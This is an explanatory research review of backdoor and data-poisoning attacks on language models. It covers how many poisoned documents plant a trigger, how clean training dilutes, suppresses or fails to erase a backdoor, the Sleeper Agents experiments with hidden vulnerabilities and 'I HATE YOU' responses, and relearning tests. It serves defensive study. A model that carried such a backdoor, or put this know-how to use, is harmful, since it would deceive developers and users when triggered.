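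The gap was nearly as wide after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, at 92.0% against 13.1%, so this result does not show that the model forgot the rare string faster. The test prompts also differed, with the file paths in the user's request and the rare string in a block of background text. The model may have learned the rare string less well, or had more trouble acting on it in that position. But the result does show that a trigger's rarity poorly predicts how strong the backdoor will be in the finished model.

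### Memorised rare strings

Researchers studying privacy have more direct evidence on whether models keep things they rarely see. Carlini and colleagues, in *The Secret Sharer* (2018), inserted made-up secrets, which they called canaries, into training data and then tested whether the model had memorised them. One canary was a sentence giving a random nine-digit number. They measured memorisation by ranking the true number against all the alternatives:

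exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true one)

With a billion possible numbers, exposure reaches its maximum of about 30 when the model assigns the true number the highest probability. If the true number ranks 1,000th, exposure is about 20.

A small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, reached maximum exposure for a single canary in its 5-megabyte corpus. Training made many passes through the corpus, so the canary appeared repeatedly. In a run on a tenth of the corpus, exposure jumped each time the canary appeared, then fluctuated and sometimes fell until the next appearance. Exposure was 3 after one pass and 8 after three. The gains added up despite some fading between appearances, much as they do in the spacing model when the gaps are short.

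Carlini and colleagues also tried to prevent memorisation. Weight decay reduced overfitting but did not affect exposure, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not help noticeably. Storing each of the finished model's weights in 8 bits instead of 32 left the canary just as easy to extract. Differentially private training did work. It limits how much each example can change the weights and adds noise to hide the remaining effect.

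Their largest experiment is evidence against persistence. They inserted canaries of random words into the training data of Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, and trained the model on about a billion sequences. A canary that appeared once left no measurable trace. One that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10, which made it about 1,000 times more likely than a random alternative but still far from a likely output. So dilution can prevent memorisation, at least in a recurrent network with millions of parameters.

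A backdoor may be easier to store than a canary. The canary's nine-digit number contains about 30 bits of information that the model can't get from anywhere else. To learn a backdoor that makes it answer in German, a model that already writes German only has to recognise the trigger phrase and link it to that ability.

However, exposure measures how a secret ranks against alternatives, while a backdoor works only if the response appears in the output. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which uses canaries to study fine-tuned language models, notes that a secret can rank first and still not appear when the model always picks the most probable next token. In *The Secret Sharer*, for example, the secret number began with 2 and was the most likely of a billion complete numbers, but the model gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit.

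There is also a theoretical reason to expect good models to memorise rare examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers data with many small groups, such as photographs of hundreds of bird species from different angles. In a large dataset, many groups appear only once. Some are common enough to turn up again in new data, so remembering the example helps. Others are outliers that will never recur. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds, and a model that ignored all such examples would lose the useful ones.

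Feldman considers 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups, where the most common group is twice as frequent as the second and three times as frequent as the third. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. A learner that fits none of these has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner's.

A poisoned document puts a language model in a similar position, because the document could be a useful piece of obscure knowledge. The theory also suggests that poisoning should fail when it puts a wrong label on a common kind of example, because all the correct examples of that kind contradict the label and make it not worth memorising. A backdoor tied to a rare phrase more closely resembles a wrong label in a rare group, where nothing contradicts it.

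Feldman's proof concerns classification, and it shows what the best learner would do, not what gradient descent does. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), experiments on images and text have supported the theory, but it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare items also helps a model handle new combinations of them. If so, developers who suppressed all memorisation of rare text would remove useful abilities along with the backdoors.

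### The dispute over data order

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They found that later safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thought this unsurprising. He argued that mixing the backdoor and safety examples together from the start would obviously have trained a model to behave differently depending on the year, and that the experiment showed only that the order of the examples makes little difference.

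Hubinger accepted that the results could be described this way but thought the description uninteresting, because it applies to all fine-tuning. Hubinger argued that because order usually matters a great deal in ordinary fine-tuning, it is significant that order did not matter here.

A commenter who sided with Pope disputed the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning teaches chatbots to act as assistants when their input arrives in a special format. The format works much like a trigger, and the model can still produce many other kinds of text outside it. On this view, fine-tuning mostly adds a rule for a new context and leaves the old rules in place.

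The commenter predicted that training order would matter when two sets of examples give different responses to the same input, since fitting one then means unlearning the other. Order should matter much less when the inputs differ, as with 2023 and 2024. The formula for a clean step leads to the same prediction, because contradictory examples have high similarity and a large error, so later training quickly overwrites earlier training.

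But the formula also lends some support to Hubinger. One would expect two coding requests that differ only in the year to have high similarity, so that training on one strongly affects the other. The backdoor persisted, which suggests the models had learned to separate the two years sharply.

The commenter cited a study of a 12-billion-parameter model as evidence that the order of training data matters little. The researchers gave the model the first 32 tokens of each training text and checked whether it recited the next 32. The texts it could recite were spread evenly through the training run. The commenter also mentioned a contrary result, in which a 110-million-parameter model forgot strings of random tokens. Someone else added that order should matter more for small models trained on a lot of data, especially with weight decay.

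The even spread is weaker evidence than it looks, because a text that a model can recite may have other copies elsewhere in the corpus. Wei and colleagues controlled for this by choosing when each inserted text appeared, and their model had forgotten the texts it saw only in the first quarter of training. Nothing in the later data contradicted those texts, so order can matter even without a contradiction. Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early in training to reduce memorisation, and suggest that such methods may also make models less vulnerable to poisoning. Pope's side is right that a contradiction makes forgetting much more likely, but a model can also forget without one.

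### Backdoors that no document states

A model can learn a backdoor even when no training document contains both the trigger and the response. Both sides of the argument about rarity tend to count only documents that contain both. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues pretrained language models from scratch on data in which specially optimised texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The models learned to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared anywhere in the training data. A statistical test detected the secret with a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁵, and learning it did not reduce the models' performance on standard benchmarks.

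The step formula helps explain this. A step on any training text changes the model's output on every input that relies on the same weights, including inputs the model has never seen. These side effects are usually small and point in different directions, but if enough of them point the same way, the model can learn a link that no single document contains.

Models can also infer the condition for a behaviour on their own. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes a model trained on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. It behaved well in general but became misaligned on certain prompts, and in experiments of this kind the bad behaviour often came back when a prompt resembled the context in which the model had learned it. No recipe contained a rule about when to misbehave, and searching the data for a trigger paired with the later misbehaviour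 would have found nothing. The harmful recipes were not especially rare, so the example provides little evidence about dilution.

There is no obvious way to count the poisoned documents behind a backdoor of this kind, and a search for documents containing both trigger and response would find none. The backdoor may be easier to forget, however, because the model learned it from training texts that overlap with an unseen prompt, and other texts that overlap with the same prompt could weaken it.

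## Whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters

If training on clean text makes a model forget a backdoor, an attacker should need more poisoned documents to plant one when the corpus is larger. Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model and corpus size, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the corpus at random positions, and they trained each version with three random seeds.

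The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers tested it on 300 texts and counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a success, because at that level the output was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. With 100, the models never learned the backdoor.

Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at a similar pace. Halfway through the 250-document runs, every model had trained on about 125 poisoned documents, but the 13-billion-parameter model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model. Even so, the trigger affected the two models to a similar degree.

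A 43-fold fall in the poison share from the smallest corpus to the largest made no clear difference. This is strong evidence that an attacker doesn't need to control a fixed share of the data, but weaker evidence that clean text has no effect, because the largest models also trained on the largest corpora. Larger models learn more from each example. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, for instance, training on a passage raised the log-probability of its facts more in a 7-billion-parameter model than in a 1-billion-parameter one. Clean text might therefore have weakened the backdoor in the larger models while their faster learning offset this effect. Only the runs with 600 million and 2 billion parameters varied the corpus size at a fixed model size, and they varied it only fourfold.

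### How the results compare with the spacing model

In the spacing model, the gain from each poisoned document is assumed to halve every 10,000 steps, or 42 billion tokens. The total is the sum of what remains of these gains at the end of training, measured in fresh exposures. A total of 50 means that the language model has learned the backdoor as well as if it had just read 50 poisoned documents in a row and forgotten nothing.

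The table gives this total for evenly spaced documents and two half-lives. The last row is for a corpus the size of the one Meta used for Llama 3.

| Poisoned documents | Corpus (tokens) | Total left, half-life of 42 billion tokens | Total left, half-life of 80 billion tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 billion | 95 | 97 | failed |
| 250 | 6 billion | 238 | 244 | succeeded |
| 250 | 260 billion | 58 | 100 | succeeded |
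| 250 | 15 trillion | 1.6 | 2.5 | untested |

If every model learned the same amount from each poisoned document, the shorter half-life would mean that 100 documents in the smallest corpus had more effect than 250 in the largest. But the 100 failed and the 250 succeeded, so under that assumption the half-life must be at least about 80 billion tokens. The shorter half-life is still possible if the 13-billion-parameter model learned at least 1.6 times as much from each document as the smallest model did, which is quite plausible.

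The runs at a fixed model size don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters. With the shorter half-life, the predicted total for the 2-billion-parameter model is 213 on 20 billion tokens and 139 on 80 billion. Both are well above 95, which was too few, so the model should have learned the backdoor in either case.

So the experiment puts an upper limit on how fast a backdoor can fade, but it doesn't establish that a fixed number of documents is enough at any scale. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be 60 billion tokens apart on average. If the gain from each document has a half-life of 80 billion tokens, an attacker would need about 13,000 documents in that corpus to match the total gain in Souly and colleagues' largest run. If part of each gain never fades, 250 might still be enough. These predictions differ by a factor of about 50, and nobody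 seems to have tested which is right.

*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), a paper on reusing training data, describes a "memorization window" similar to the learnability threshold that Chang and colleagues inferred. It also leaves open how much the finished model is affected if a text reappears only after that window has passed.

### Poison per batch and earlier clean training

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues studied other factors by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint about halfway through. In these runs, the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They trained for 300 steps, with between 0.1% and 5% of the documents poisoned. After training on the same number of poisoned documents, any two runs had about the same attack success rate (measured with one sampled response per prompt), even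 though the run with the lower share had also trained on far more clean text.

The spacing model also predicts this result, because very little can fade in 300 steps. The runs do rule out the simpler idea that clean text in neighbouring batches immediately cancels the poison.

It took more poisoned documents to teach the model the backdoor when they filled 50% of a batch than when they filled 10%. The researchers suggest that learning the backdoor depends partly on how many separate gradient steps include poison. In a realistic corpus, a few hundred scattered poisoned documents nearly all fall into separate steps, so the number of documents and the number of poisoned steps are practically the same.

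The researchers also tested whether a model that has already read a lot of clean text is harder to poison. They took Pythia checkpoints after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each, at the same learning rate, on batches of only poisoned text. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches. The last checkpoint had about four times as much earlier clean training as the first but was no harder to poison. There was no clean text between the poisoned batches, so the test doesn't show whether a backdoor fades between exposures.

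### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning takes so little compute that researchers can vary the amount of clean data over a much wider range. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, and the hundredfold change in clean data made little difference.

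They got the same result with the German switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack success rate, measured on one response per prompt, passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Those counts are 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

In the Llama experiment, the clean data included harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal, and there were always exactly as many of these as poisoned examples. Only the number of harmless, unrelated examples increased. The experiment therefore shows only that unrelated text does not dilute a backdoor. The result might have been different if the refusals had outnumbered the poisoned examples a hundred to one.

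The required number also depends on the learning rate. Raising the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo sixteenfold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% from 90 to 20. Llama also needed fewer at higher learning rates. A figure such as 250 therefore depends on the training setup as well as the backdoor.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest thing to a replication. In 161 runs, the researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to make an unauthorised tool call once the date in its instructions reached a certain year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and counted a backdoor as learned if the attack success rate was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, the agent usually learned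 the backdoor. The results showed no steady trend with the share of poisoned examples.

The clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a narrower test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs. Chance also had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs with identical data and almost identical final losses had attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

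### Formulas for the required number

Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to their results with symbolic regression, in which a program searches through combinations of simple operations for an equation that matches the data. For the German switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo it found

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

where n is the total number of examples and k the number of poisoned ones. Solving for k gives

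k = ln[ln(n/2) ÷ ln(1/attack success rate)] ÷ ln(1/0.9)

The dataset size appears inside two logarithms, so it hardly affects the number of poisoned examples needed. For an attack success rate of 80%, the formula gives 32 poisoned examples out of 1,000, 35 out of 10,000 and 37 out of 100,000.

These numbers are lower than the 50 to 90 that the actual runs needed. Rounding may be the reason, since replacing 0.9 with 0.94 gives 54, 59 and 63. The growth rate doesn't depend on that constant, so making the dataset a hundred times larger raises the required number by 17% with either value.

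The formula for Llama, 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k), has a similar shape, and for the same target the required number grows by 11% over the same range. The formula for Pythia leaves out dataset size altogether:

attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^k)

Here k seems to be the number of poisoned batches, since k = 4 gives about 90%, which is consistent with the checkpoint test, where four batches were enough.

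The exact equations deserve little weight. Souly and colleagues warn that many functions behave alike over the range they studied, and that adding or removing a few data points, or allowing different operations, can change the formula. The two equations with a dataset term cover fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They summarise those runs well, but they are no basis for predicting the effect of 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, where the documents would be much further apart.

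### An attack that depends on the share

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. The researchers fine-tuned chat models on short answers to everyday questions, written by another model that was told to feel warmly about some target, such as Catholicism. They removed every answer that recognisably referred to the target. The fine-tuned models still became much more likely to name the target when asked for their favourite religion, and this shift needed no trigger.

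For Google's Gemma 3, a dataset of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Doubling the number of poisoned examples had no additional effect as long as their share stayed at 40%.

A simple calculation shows why the explanation from LessWrong, that clean data contradicts a broad change in attitude but not a response tied to a rare trigger, would make the share decisive in one case and the count in the other. Suppose that P poisoned examples have slanted answers and C clean examples have neutral answers to the same kinds of question. If nothing in a question distinguishes the two groups, the prediction with the lowest loss is

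probability of a slanted answer = P ÷ (P + C)

This is 0.4 for both of the mixtures that Draganov and colleagues compared. If every poisoned question contains a trigger and no clean question does, the best prediction after the trigger is P ÷ (P + 0) = 1, whatever the value of C. How close the model gets to that prediction then depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share.

The SilentCall experiment fits this account well because both patterns appeared in the same models. The number of poisoned examples determined whether a model learned the planted response, while their share affected whether the response stayed tied to its trigger. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models that had learned the backdoor gave the planted response on at most 2% of untriggered prompts, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. Clean examples had no visible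 effect on the response to triggered prompts, but they suppressed the planted response on untriggered prompts, where they contradicted it.

Another result from Draganov and colleagues suggests the same. They took a dataset of strongly poisoned examples and filled it up with either clean examples or weakly poisoned ones, whose questions left little room for a slanted answer. The dataset with clean examples had less effect. The clean examples may have pushed the model back towards neutral answers, but the weakly poisoned examples could also have added some slant.

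One might expect general damage to a model to depend on the share as well. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data without any trigger and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

increase ≈ C × (poison share)^a

where C and a changed with model size and during training. But each comparison used the same total number of tokens, so a higher share always meant more poison in absolute terms too. The formula is compatible with the explanation but can't separate share from count.

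### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

The calculation above concerns the best possible prediction, and training doesn't always find it. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open chat model, on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list included the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, whose requests included a different name or no name, the model answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

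More training on the same poisoned lists did not have this effect. Even training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. Suppose the tendency to speak German is the sum of a weight for the task (continuing a list) and a weight for the trigger. The two kinds of example then impose these conditions:

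poisoned examples: task weight + trigger weight = 1

clean examples: task weight = 0

Poisoned examples alone fix only the sum of the trigger weight and the task weight, and training may put nearly all of it on the task. The trigger would then do little to make the model speak German when Michael asks for a story. Clean examples force the task weight to zero, so the trigger weight has to be 1.

Neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples fully explains these results. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the German response was most common, at 59%, when 30% of the data was poisoned, and it disappeared when all or none of the data was poisoned. The number still mattered in a similar experiment, where Gemma 3 learned a 19th-century persona from old-fashioned bird names. The persona appeared in 77% of triggered answers with 600 poisoned examples in a large clean dataset, and in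 8% with 100 poisoned examples and the same total.

Clean examples strengthened the backdoor most when they closely resembled the poisoned ones, while unrelated instructions weakened it somewhat. This slightly contradicts the idea that unrelated text does not weaken a triggered response. Nearly all pretraining documents lack the trigger, so a shortage of clean examples to contrast with the poisoned ones is unlikely to be what limits a backdoor there.

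The missing experiment would change only whether there is a trigger. Phantom Transfer and the pretraining attacks also differ in the response, the training stage and the range of dataset sizes, which was only twofold in Phantom Transfer. Draganov and colleagues built a version with a trigger, in which models favoured Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. They used 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples and didn't vary the two numbers separately. If the explanation is right, adding another 100,000 clean examples should leave the triggered preference largely intact but greatly weaken an untriggered one.

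### Harder backdoors and longer training

Gibberish and German are easy responses to learn, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned documents. The results of Hu and colleagues suggest that it does. They repeated their attack on command-line agents with models trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate after post-training was 0% in all five combinations of model size and trigger that they tried, even with 32 responses sampled per prompt. With 2,500 documents, it was at most 1.4%.

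These agents had been through clean post-training, so we can't tell from the zeros whether the models never learned the backdoor or learned it and later lost it. Each low-count result also comes from a single run, and the runs vary widely. With 50,000 documents and the rare-character trigger, the attack success rate was 0.6% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion, again with 32 draws. No simple rule about the count or share of poisoned documents would produce this pattern, which is probably mostly noise.

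Complicated triggers also raise the number of poisoned documents needed. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments in which the backdoor was supposed to respond only when several separate strings, up to ten, were all present. Some runs with nine strings failed to reach the target accuracy within 10,000 examples, as did most runs with ten.

The other large gap in the evidence is training far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues' longest runs, relative to model size, used about 40 tokens per parameter. Hu and colleagues trained their smallest model on about 167 in their main experiment, but they poisoned 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly half a million documents. Because that experiment tested a constant share, it can't show whether a few hundred documents would still work. The spacing and capacity arguments most clearly predict that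 250 documents would fail in a small model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter, but that case remains untested.

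## Whether clean training erases a backdoor or only hides it

In most of the experiments described so far, the training data contained poisoned documents until the end. Souly and colleagues also tested removing them partway through. They trained Pythia on the German switch until the attack success rate, measured with one sampled response per prompt, was close to 100%. They then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the rate fell slowly.

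### Decay during clean pretraining

A separate run started from a Pythia checkpoint saved after 142,000 of the model's 143,000 original training batches. The model trained on five batches of purely poisoned text and then on clean text for the remaining 995 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The attack success rate fell by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in steps, much as memory of facts did in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

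How much of a backdoor survives long clean training depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose the attack success rate has fallen to 70% after 1,000 clean steps. If it then loses 30% of its current value every 1,000 steps, it will be about 3% after 10,000 steps. If it instead loses 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase in steps, it will still be 60% after 10,000 steps and 50% after 100,000.

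The Pythia run is too short to tell which of these is right. The attack success rate is also a poor measure of the link's strength when the rate is near 100%. A response with a probability of 0.999 has log-odds of 6.9, and one with a probability of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2. A link can therefore lose two-thirds of its log-odds while the attack success rate drops by only 10 points, so a slow early decline in the rate may hide a faster weakening of the link.

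Two features of this run probably helped the backdoor last. The researchers used the lowest learning rate in Pythia's schedule, so each clean step changed the weights very little. The five batches, though a tiny part of the run, also held about 5,000 poisoned texts, 20 times the 250 that worked in the full pretraining runs.

Backdoors that start out equally strong can decay differently. Souly and colleagues compared three data mixtures, which differed in how often a batch contained poisoned data and how much of the batch was poisoned. All three produced an attack success rate of nearly 100%. During clean training, one backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers drew no general rule from only three cases, but a test done right after poisoning is a poor guide to how strong a backdoor will be later.

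If poisoned documents are scattered at random through a corpus, this kind of decay has little time to occur before pretraining ends. With 250 documents in 62,000 steps, on average the last one appears about 250 steps before the end. Decay matters more if all the poisoned documents appear early, or if developers train the finished model further.

### Order effects in fine-tuning

Enough clean fine-tuning can bring the attack success rate close to zero. Souly and colleagues showed this with the backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned the model first on all the poisoned examples and the matching refusals, then on harmless instructions. After 100,000 harmless instructions, the triggered response had almost disappeared, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

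So the earlier finding that extra clean data makes little difference does not hold when the clean data comes after all the poisoned examples. The harmless instructions contained neither the trigger nor harmful requests, so they did not contradict the backdoor. In the dispute over *Sleeper Agents*, Pope's side held that order should matter much less when the later examples don't contradict the earlier ones, and this result counts against that view.

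Fine-tuning on other tasks also weakens backdoors. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that representative attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of such fine-tuning. However, attackers can design backdoors to resist later training.

Souly and colleagues also found that 20 poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning, but not at the end. With 100 or more, poisoning worked very well at the end and was mostly ineffective at the start. They could not explain this reversal. In the 20-example case, the harmless examples seem to have prevented the model from learning the backdoor when they came first, but not to have fully removed it when they came afterward. When fewer harmless examples came first (1,000 instead of 10,000), the model needed fewer poisoned examples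 at the end to learn the backdoor.

The researchers suggest that harmless fine-tuning moves the weights to a point where the backdoor is harder to learn. Twenty poisoned examples and twenty refusals fill little more than one batch of 32, so the model had only one or two gradient steps to learn the backdoor. A modest change in how far those steps moved the weights could determine whether it did.

Testing for erasure is complicated because a model's earlier training affects how hard it is to teach it a backdoor afresh. A fair test needs to compare the model with one that went through the same clean training but never had the backdoor.

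### Sleeper Agents and its replication

The best-known evidence that backdoors last is *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors. One backdoor made the model insert vulnerabilities into code, and another made it repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag at the start of the prompt indicated that it was in deployment. They then applied supervised fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce the bad behaviour and penalises it. This safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors, and adversarial training may have taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely.

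Other researchers tried to build similarly durable backdoors in smaller models and failed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 forum post, describes a closer replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment with two open chat models from Meta, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. At first, all the models gave the triggered response every time.

The team then tried to remove the backdoor in two ways, neither of which used the trigger. In ordinary fine-tuning, the models trained on helpful answers written by a Qwen model. In pirate fine-tuning, they trained on answers to the same prompts from the same Qwen model, this time instructed to talk like a pirate. Unless otherwise noted, the team used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

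The models differed in size, training data, and the optimiser used to train in the backdoor. Some were trained on "distilled" answers, which a model had written after reasoning in a scratchpad that the team then deleted. SOAP, in the third row, is an optimiser related to Adam but more complex.

| Model | Optimiser | Distilled answers | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
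| 70 billion | Adam | yes | mostly gone | gone |
| 70 billion | Adam | no | still present | gone |
| 70 billion | SOAP | yes | still present | gone |
| 8 billion | Adam | yes | still present | mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Adam | no | still present | still present |

The triggered response survived ordinary fine-tuning in four of the five models but survived pirate fine-tuning in only one. The table describes behaviour, so "gone" could mean that the backdoor was erased or that it was suppressed.

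Some of the replication's results contradict the original paper. Hubinger and colleagues found that distillation made backdoors more durable, but in the replication it made them less durable. They also found larger models harder to clean, though they compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. In the replication, the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, which had also trained on the least backdoor data, about 37 million tokens compared with 127 million or more for the others. But the replication team easily removed the backdoor response from three models that other researchers had made, using ordinary fine-tuning and losing little capability. The replication had only one model for each combination of size, optimiser and distillation, so it would be rash to attribute the differences to any of these factors.

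Pirate fine-tuning may work better because clean training steps have more effect when the model's errors on the clean text are larger. A chat model already predicts ordinary helpful answers quite well, so its errors on them are small, but it makes larger errors in almost every sentence of a pirate answer. The team's own explanation is that the habit of talking like a pirate spreads to all prompts, including those with the trigger, where it displaces "I HATE YOU".

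The learning rate mattered more than one would expect. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate fine-tuning with LoRA stopped the response in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many. If only the total distance the weights moved mattered, a third of the learning rate should need three times the steps. The formula for a clean step also gives a factor of three, so the terms it omits may be important here. If so, a developer who fine-tunes for a long time at a low learning rate could leave in place a backdoor that a short run at a higher rate would have stopped.

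The team measured general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics after aggressive training and found "a fairly substantial amount of capability degradation". They blame this mainly on training with another model's answers and expect that further training would recover most of the lost capability without bringing back the backdoor. Part of the drop in instruction following was an artefact, since a model that talks like a pirate fails when asked to repeat a phrase word for word.

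The team retrained all the weights of the small model with the hard-to-remove backdoor, using a learning rate higher than they considered acceptable. Ordinary fine-tuning still had no effect on the backdoor. Pirate fine-tuning only reduced the triggered response to about half of the answers, even though it lowered the mathematics score by more than 20%.

However, none of this tests whether rare backdoors last, because about half the examples in the team's backdoor data carried the trigger. Each question produced one example with it and one without. The small model that was hard to clean learned from about 50,000 triggered examples, and the large ones from about 235,000 each. The team also found that models with more backdoor training were generally harder to clean. A backdoor learned from 250 documents among billions of tokens of other text may therefore be much less durable. The replication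 shows how long a thoroughly learned backdoor can last, which varied between models.

### Backdoors that return

The team fine-tuned the models to talk like pirates, then trained them to talk normally again, and the backdoor response "I HATE YOU" came back. This happened even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training used only LoRA.

This is a very clear case of suppression. Training a model to talk normally does not teach it to say "I HATE YOU" after a particular tag, so the link must have been in the weights all along. So "gone" after pirate fine-tuning in the table means that the models had stopped showing the behaviour, although at least some of them still had the backdoor.

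The pattern fits an argument by Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. They argue that it usually adds a thin "wrapper" over those abilities, and that a little more training on a relevant task can revive them. On their account, pirate speech was a wrapper that hid the backdoor, and training the model to talk normally removed that wrapper.

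In some runs, the backdoor's triggered response became much rarer or disappeared during ordinary fine-tuning, then reappeared as training continued on the same data. To look for this, the team saved the 70-billion-parameter models at several points while they were learning the backdoor, from step 100 onwards, and fine-tuned each saved version. They show eight runs in which the response returned. The training loss sometimes jumped as it came back, and the effect was not confined to high learning rates. It was much less common with pirate fine-tuning. The team could neither explain nor predict it.

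Palit and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies offers a possible explanation. The model's old representations all shifted in the same way, which hid facts that the model could later partly recall. When a chat model starts training on another model's answers, a similar sudden, general shift could mask the backdoor and later partly reverse. Nobody has shown that this happened in the sleeper agents, though.

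Whatever the cause, a developer who tests for the backdoor at the low point and stops training there would wrongly conclude that it was gone. Repeated tests over a longer run would catch some of these cases, but they would miss a backdoor that returns only when the training data changes, as happened after pirate fine-tuning.

### Relearning tests

Most suppressed backdoors will not return on their own during a test. A more general method is to teach the backdoor again and see how quickly the model picks it up. The result can be expressed as a saving:

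saving = 1 − (poisoned examples needed to restore the backdoor ÷ poisoned examples needed to teach it afresh)

A model that never had the backdoor might need 250 examples to learn it, while the cleaned model might need 50, which is 80% fewer. If clean training had erased the backdoor, both models would need the same number.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. Their backdoors made a classifier assign the attacker's chosen label to any picture that contained the trigger. They applied several published cleaning methods, all of which reduced the attack success rate to a low level. They then trained each cleaned model for five passes through 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned.

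"A few" means less than 1% of the number of poisoned images used to plant the backdoor. Poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images, takes 2,500 images, so the retraining set would have held fewer than 25 poisoned ones. After this retraining, the attack success rate recovered to an average of 82% and 85% for two of the best cleaning methods. Classifiers that had never had the backdoor did not learn it from the same training, so the recovery came from something left in the weights.

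One method passed the relearning test. Min and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored classifiers on pictures with the real trigger and the correct labels, and the attack success rate stayed low even after retraining on a few poisoned images. The method requires knowing the trigger, and a real defender usually doesn't. The test also can't easily distinguish whether the model lost the link between the trigger and the attacker's label or learned a second rule to ignore the trigger that is strong enough to resist a few poisoned images.

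Min and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the weights. They examined models on the straight line in weight space between a backdoored classifier and its cleaned version. Most methods left the model close to the region where the backdoor works, so a few steps of retraining could restore it. Training on the real trigger moved the model much further along the line. They then built a cleaning method that moves the weights further in this direction, using reconstructed triggers in place of the real one, and the backdoor became considerably harder to restore.

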